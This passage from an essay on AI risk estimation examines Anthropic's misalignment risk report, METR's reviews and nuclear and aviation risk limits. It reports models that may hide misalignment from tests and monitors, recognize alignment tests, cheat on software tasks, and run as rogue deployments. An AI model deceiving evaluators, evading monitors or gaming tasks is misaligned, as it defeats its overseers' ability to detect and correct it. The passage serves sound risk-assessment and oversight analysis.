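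The doubt also affects the safeguards. In nearly two-thirds of the cases where a misaligned model passes the tests in this example, the model has strong covert capabilities, which would also help it evade monitors. Suppose monitors fail against 30% of misaligned models without such capabilities and 90% of those with them. The chance that the model is misaligned and the monitors fail is then about 0.9%. Multiplying the 1.4% chance of misalignment by the monitors' average failure rate across all misaligned models would give only 0.5%, because it ignores a common-cause failure: the same capabilities can defeat both the tests and the monitors.

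The same problem affects the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

- its experience with earlier models
- experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned
- the way it trained the current models
- its alignment assessment, which is a set of tests for misaligned behavior

Anthropic says that each reason alone suggests only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but independent reasons can together support a stronger conclusion. Suppose an initial estimate of 50% would fall to 20% given either of two of the reasons alone, and to 30% given either of the other two. All four together would lower it to about 1% if they are independent, but only to about 20% if they all repeat the same evidence. At least two of Anthropic's reasons, the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment,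 depend on models being unable to hide signs of misalignment, so the estimate should be somewhere between those figures.

Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it expects. It also had Claude review the assessment, but that review would provide little assurance if Anthropic had underestimated those capabilities.

### What "low" could mean in numbers

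None of the eight claims contains a number. Some organizations define words for probability numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. Even with those definitions, "very unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

Suppose two people fully accept Anthropic's argument. For simplicity, they estimate the chance of a catastrophe instead of its expected harm, and ignore the two sources that Anthropic sets aside. For known and context-dependent misalignment, they multiply the chance of a catastrophe if nothing stops it by the chance that the safeguards fail. For pervasive misalignment, they also multiply by the chance that such misalignment exists.

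| Kind of misalignment | Worried reader | Confident reader |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 5% × 33% = 1.65% | 0.1% × 5% = 0.005% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 10% × 50% × 45% = 2.25% | 0.1% × 5% × 20% = 0.001% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 5% × 33% = 1.65% | 0.1% × 5% = 0.005% |
| Total | 5.55% | 0.011% |

One reader estimates the risk at about 1 in 18, and the other at about 1 in 9,000, which is 500 times lower. In the earlier spending model, with a loss of $1 billion and k at 0.1, the first reader would spend another $17 million on safeguards and the second would spend nothing.

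Without a scale, readers also can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold when it rose from "very low" to "low".

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made the related complaint that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before the behavior counted as evidence of dangerous goals. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She considers AI companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove.

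Even a wide range, such as 0.01% to 1%, would give critics something to dispute without suggesting false precision.

### What METR found

METR's three reviews reached similar conclusions with different amounts of access.

| Review | What METR had to work with | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers to a checklist, an interview with one employee | Agreed that the risk was very low |
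| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Best guess was that the risk was low |

The 2025 review shows why it helps for reviewers to be able to ask questions. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of its aims only if training has not taught it to make that reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The problem remains, since thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among the topics of the August 2026 report.

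METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had very limited capabilities. But it objected that the model might have misaligned tendencies that did not appear in its written reasoning. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that the model recognized its alignment tests.

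In March 2026, METR agreed with three of the four key claims about Opus 4.6. It was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. That claim was a forerunner of the August claim about covert capabilities. METR had found, for instance, that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its runs on one set of long software tasks. Cheating is far less serious than a hidden plan to cause harm, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some low-severity misbehavior, so it could have missed other problems too.

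METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record was less complete than it seemed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the January break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6, during a test rather than in public use. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August.

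The third review was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They described their review as relatively lightweight, and had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced closer access for outside evaluators. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

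Anthropic had the right to veto both 2026 reviews. That could have biased the public record toward favorable reviews, but there is little sign that it did. In March, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. In October, Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

### Why the argument may not hold for later models

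Jurkovic and colleagues found the case against misalignment inadequate but could still accept the rating, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe poses little risk whatever its aims. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.06%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being that capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 3%. To bring it back to 0.06%, the developer would need to reduce the chance of misalignment, the chance of safeguard failure, or both, by a combined factor of 50.

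Anthropic has found it harder to provide evidence that its models have limited capabilities. In 2025, it could point out that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them and doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

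According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, meaning models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such acceleration is a separate danger, but many of the same skills would help a misaligned model cause harm.

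Newer models have already replaced those of July. Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released up to then. One limitation Anthropic lists for its August assessment is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, so a developer can't count on gradual warning.

A developer can make such an argument safer by stating in advance what would invalidate it. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed assumptions that had to hold for its conclusion to apply to later models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because a model in wide use at a rival company would have more opportunities to undermine research there. METR also asked for testable predictions about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete. If a model then completes a task the developer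 predicted it couldn't, the developer knows it needs a new argument.

Later reviewers may know more than they can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers saw extensive private data and could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In March, by contrast, METR found that the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on its conclusions. Cotra wants reviewers to publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the reviewers as well as the companies.

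### What OpenAI and Google publish

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specify levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. Neither gives a probability of losing control. A planner can use them to see what each company intends to do when a model becomes more capable, but not how likely the company thinks its safeguards are to fail.

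METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a common assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study, which examined the risk from misaligned agents that the companies used internally. It focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run without the developer's permission. The study covered one month, before the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its own risk rating.

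Cotra wrote in September 2026 that no company had made public safety claims covering all the important questions about loss of control. That includes Anthropic, even though it has set out its argument in unusual detail.

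## Deciding whether the odds are good enough to proceed

Even when a risk is rated "low," someone still has to decide whether it is low enough for the developer to proceed. Nuclear and aviation regulators have been setting numerical thresholds for acceptable risk for decades.

### Limits for reactors and aircraft

The best-known American nuclear figure is a probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. Core damage means the fuel overheats so badly that it could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material. In June 1990 the NRC's commissioners called this figure a "very useful" benchmark for judging rules meant to prevent accidents (Chilk, 1990, *SECY-89-102*).

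A damaged core harms the public mainly if the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, fails too. For new designs, the NRC said this building should fail in no more than 1 in 10 core damage accidents. Combined with the figure for core damage, this allows the core and the building to both fail about once in 100,000 reactor-years. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, recommended the same number as a goal for large releases that happen before people nearby have had time to leave.

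These figures stand in for a health goal. The NRC wants reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. If that risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, reactors can add up to 1 in 2 million. Engineers usually work with the frequency of core damage because it is easier to calculate than the number of deaths.

The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety drew up the first trial goals in 1980 and also compared nuclear power with coal. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount, and a goal of fewer than two.

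The committee doubted that anyone could show convincingly that cores would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made such claims too uncertain. It therefore wanted separate limits for the core and the containment building, and asked for a good second barrier rather than a lower estimate of how often cores melt. NRC staff later offered to accept an engineering rule in place of the 1-in-10 figure if the rule gave comparable protection.

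None of these numbers is a condition for getting a license, because the commissioners thought the uncertainties were still too large. Eleven days after the first memo, they also declined to make the industry's target for new reactors, 1 in 100,000, an official goal (Chilk, 1990, *SECY-90-16*).

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour covers a single type of failure that would prevent a safe landing. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this severity and gave each an equal share of that rate.

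Measured per year of operation, the core damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 is stricter than the aircraft limit for all 100 types of fault combined. The aircraft limit is one in a billion per flight hour for each type of fault. For an aircraft that flies continuously for a year, that comes to about 1 in 114,000 for each type, or 1 in 1,140 for all 100.

### Russell's one in a hundred million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. He says this would be "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

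| What the limit covers | Limit | Exposure unit |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage in a US reactor | 1 in 10,000 | One reactor-year |
| Failure of the containment building in a new US design | 1 in 10 | One core damage accident |
| One type of catastrophic aircraft fault | 1 in 1 billion | One flight hour |
| Loss of control of AI (Russell) | 1 in 100 million | One year |

Russell's limit for extinction risk is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's core damage benchmark, which is not a requirement. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million per year and reasons that the limit for extinction must be at least ten times lower. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's starting point as one in a million. Both starting points are much lower than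 the NRC's benchmark.

Actual reactors don't support the figure of one in ten million either. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, report core damage estimates for 61 American reactors that range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year. Estimates for new designs go as low as 4 in 100 million, so one in ten million fairly describes what some designers claim. The historical rate is much higher, at about 1 in 2,600 per reactor-year, based on one count of six core damage accidents in 15,400 reactor-years worldwide. Siu and colleagues caution, though, that reactors differ widely and have improved.

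A better argument for a strict limit is that extinction is much worse than a meltdown. How much stricter the limit should be depends on how we count deaths. If we only care about the risk to each individual, the NRC's health goal would allow a 1-in-2-million annual chance of extinction, which is 50 times looser than Russell's limit. If we care about the expected number of deaths, the limit should be far stricter than Russell's. The loosest limit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) for an accident killing 1,000 people is one in a million per year, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. In a world of 8 billion people, an extinction limit that allowed the same number of expected deaths would be about 1 in 8 trillion per year. Russell's limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year.

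His limit falls between those two results, but nothing in nuclear practice supports choosing that particular value. He also treats losing control and extinction as the same event, although people might survive a loss of control.

Nobody could demonstrate such a low risk from experience, because by the rule of three that would take 300 million years without a failure. A developer would have to rely on an argument, and the total risk could then easily depend on the chance that the argument was wrong. For a similar reason, the NRC cautioned readers of its 1990 reactor study about estimates below 1 in 100,000 per year. For now, Russell's standard would effectively ban any system that might plausibly escape control.

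But his objection to current plans doesn't depend on the exact limit. The interview lists three technology executives who put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25%. Even 10% spread over 30 years is about 1 in 300 per year, more than 30 times the NRC's benchmark for a damaged core. Anyone who accepts the executives' odds has reason to object under either standard.

### Whether AI should have numerical limits

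Most developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. One might require tighter security once a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. Koessler and colleagues point out that such thresholds can hide large differences in risk. A company might unknowingly accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster from biological weapons and a 1-in-10 chance from loss of control. A risk threshold would put both dangers on the same scale and let the company choose the cheapest safeguards that met the threshold.

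A bad result is also harder to explain away if the company has to state its limit before seeing the estimate. Otherwise, a team that hoped for 1% and got 4% can easily persuade itself that 4% is acceptable.

The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. Past incidents provide little data, and the relevant information is split between developers, who know their models, and governments, who know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. They would also let companies compare estimates directly with a limit, but only as one consideration among several. For example, an estimate above the limit might require a company to tell its board or regulator, or to run more tests.

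That seems right for estimates that vary 500-fold, like those of the two imagined readers of Anthropic's August report. But even a very rough estimate can rule out a project if its lowest plausible value is above the limit.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with fixed rules that apply whatever the estimated odds. AI developers could adopt some fixed rules now. For example, a rule requiring someone to check every test machine for an open internet connection would have addressed the fault behind the 2026 break-ins.

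The developer should not choose the limit when other people would bear most of the loss. In the spending model, a company that pays for only a tenth of the damage stops spending when the remaining risk is ten times as high as if it paid for everything. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. In an interview reported in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell likewise asked governments to set acceptable levels for each kind of consequence. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has set in advance.

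A regulator would also have to divide the limit among developers. If ten companies could each run a 1-in-10,000 risk per year, the public would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. American space regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Koessler and colleagues warn against letting each AI company count only the risk it adds to the risk its competitors already create, which would let every company use the others' recklessness as an excuse.

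### What to do with a wide range

When an estimate is a range, someone has to choose which value to compare with the limit. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines. Siu and colleagues describe a reactor whose core damage probability has a 5% chance of being below 1 in a million per year and a 5% chance of being above 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times higher because the highest values pull it up. NRC staff considered also comparing a value near the top of the range with the guidelines, but settled on the mean alone.

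Comparing the mean estimate with the limit makes sense for failures that people can repair. For a loss of control, it is safer to require the whole estimated range to be below the limit, because analysts often make their ranges too narrow and nobody can correct the mistake afterward.

| Option | Whole range below the limit | Limit inside the range | Whole range above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
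| Proceed | Yes, with conditions for reopening the decision | Not as planned | No |
| Add safeguards | If they are cheap for the risk they remove | If they bring the top of the range below the limit | If they bring the top of the range below the limit |
| Reduce exposure | Usually unnecessary | Useful if risk falls with use | Rarely enough alone |
| Buy better evidence | Only to look for missing scenarios | Often the best first step | Only if there is reason to doubt the bottom of the range |
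| Stop | No | If the other options fail or cost too much | Yes, unless a redesign changes the estimate |

A team should still add cheap safeguards when its range falls below the limit. British regulators, for example, treat a risk as unacceptable above one level and broadly acceptable below a second, lower level. Between the two, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

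When the limit is inside the range, a study is often valuable because it could change the decision, but only if it can lower the top of the range. A thousand more tests without a failure won't do that if the worry is that the model can tell when it is being tested.

Reducing exposure can also lower the risk by less than expected. If each run has a small, independent chance of failure, halving the number of runs roughly halves the risk. But in the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw, cutting deployment from a million runs to 500,000 lowers the chance of at least one failure only from 10% to 9.9%, because a flawed model would almost certainly fail either way. Starting small is still a good way to learn about failures that people can undo, but it is dangerous when failures are irreversible.

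The limit on acceptable risk must be set before the risk is estimated, because the same evidence can lead to different decisions under different limits. The two readers of Anthropic's report put the risk at 1 in 18 and 1 in 9,000. They would disagree about whether to proceed if the limit were 1%, but both would decide against it if the limit were 1 in 10,000, which the lower estimate only just exceeds.

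### A worked recommendation

The team with the coding agent wants to use it on all the company's software for a year. Some of the files belong to customers, so the company first agrees with them that the chance of at least one unapproved transfer during the year must be no more than 5%.

As before, the agent makes about 100 attempts a year, and the access controls and the monitor each fail on 1 attempt in 100. Both rely on the same list of approved servers. Two engineers have guessed how often that list is wrong, one at 1 in 10,000 attempts and the other at 1 in 500. The lower guess gives a 2% chance of a transfer during the year, the higher one gives 19%, and the limit lies between the two.

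| Option | Resulting range | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed as planned | 2% to 19% | None |
| Have a person approve transfers, catching 9 in 10 of the remaining failures | 0.2% to 2% | $300,000 in staff time |
| Use the agent on a fifth of the projects | 0.4% to 4% | $800,000 in lost benefits |
| Correct and test the list | Depends on the result | $20,000 |
| Stop | 0% | $1 million in lost benefits |

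The team starts with the list because it is the source of the uncertainty and is easy to check. Staff remove the mistakes they can find, then look up 15,000 unapproved servers of the kinds the agent has tried to reach. If the list wrongly allows none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 for its error rate, and the top of the range falls to 3%. The top would be about 4% with one mistake and just over 5% with two, so the team decides in advance to pay for human approval if it finds two or more.

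The list passes with no mistakes. Even a perfect list would leave a 1% chance of a transfer during the year, because the two safeguards can still fail independently on the same attempt. The team writes:

> We recommend using the coding agent on all company software for one year. Before we made any estimate, our customers agreed to accept at most a 5% chance of at least one unapproved transfer. We estimated the chance at 2% to 19% before we corrected the list of approved servers, and we now estimate it at 1% to 3%. Security staff outside the project tested the list on 15,000 servers and found no mistakes. The estimate assumes 100 attempts a year and that the test servers resemble those the agent will try to reach. It covers only files that leave over the network. We will pause the agent and repeat the analysis if it is on course to make more than 170 attempts, if we replace the model, or if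 any file gets out.

The same calculation gives the figure of 170, the number of attempts at which the top of the range would reach 5%. The last condition matters because a transfer would be unlikely if the estimate were right. If one happened, that would be a good reason to doubt the estimate.

For a loss of control, the team could use the same procedure but would have fewer good options. No inexpensive test would lower the top of the range, and the customers couldn't agree to the risk on everyone else's behalf. The team's remaining options would be to withhold permissions the system would need to cause irreversible harm, or not to run it.

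### When a developer grades itself

A team that wanted a quick approval could have reported only the lower guess without lying, and its estimate would have been 2%, well below the limit. Lowering an estimate this way gets easier when there are more uncertain factors. If a developer multiplies three of them and halves each one, an estimate of 4% becomes 0.5%.

A limit makes the problem worse because it rewards low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, and that companies use outside assessors who each judge only one step of a scenario. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the total toward a desired answer. The developer could still steer it by choosing which scenarios to include and how to combine the steps, so someone independent should check those choices too.

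In an older report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that nuclear plant owners calculated their own accident odds without minimum standards, and that the calculations covered damage to the reactor core but left out the pools that hold used fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since endorsed technical standards and peer review for these calculations. It also has its own risk models of American plants, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the owners' figures.

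An outside auditor helps less if the developer chooses the auditor, pays for the work and can hire somebody else next year. METR's criticisms of Anthropic show that reviewers can be frank even when a developer can veto publication. But a regulator would be unwise to depend on such frankness, and should at least decide what the auditor must examine.

### Rules and commitments by late 2026

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. The agreement let them use capability thresholds for this. Koessler and colleagues found no company that had set a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

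In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published an edition of its AI Safety Index covering eight companies. According to Cumming, the expert reviewers found that none had a robust strategy for controlling systems smarter than humans. In the same announcement, Russell said the companies admitted the risk could be as high as one in three and could "neither justify nor improve" their figures.

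The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of developers who sign it. Signing is voluntary and helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Touzet and colleagues note, the Code calls on them to model systemic risks, including loss of control. Signatories also agree to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in words or numbers. They must set acceptance criteria with a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The criteria must refer to a model's capabilities and can also include risk estimates. The Code sets no maximum probability of losing control, so each developer still proposes its own limit.

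Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to the White House. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that they had until December 31 to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An audit of those controls could show whether a company's monitors were switched on and whether staff followed up on alerts. The auditors would also need an estimate of the remaining risk, and a limit not chosen by the company, to judge whether that risk was acceptable.
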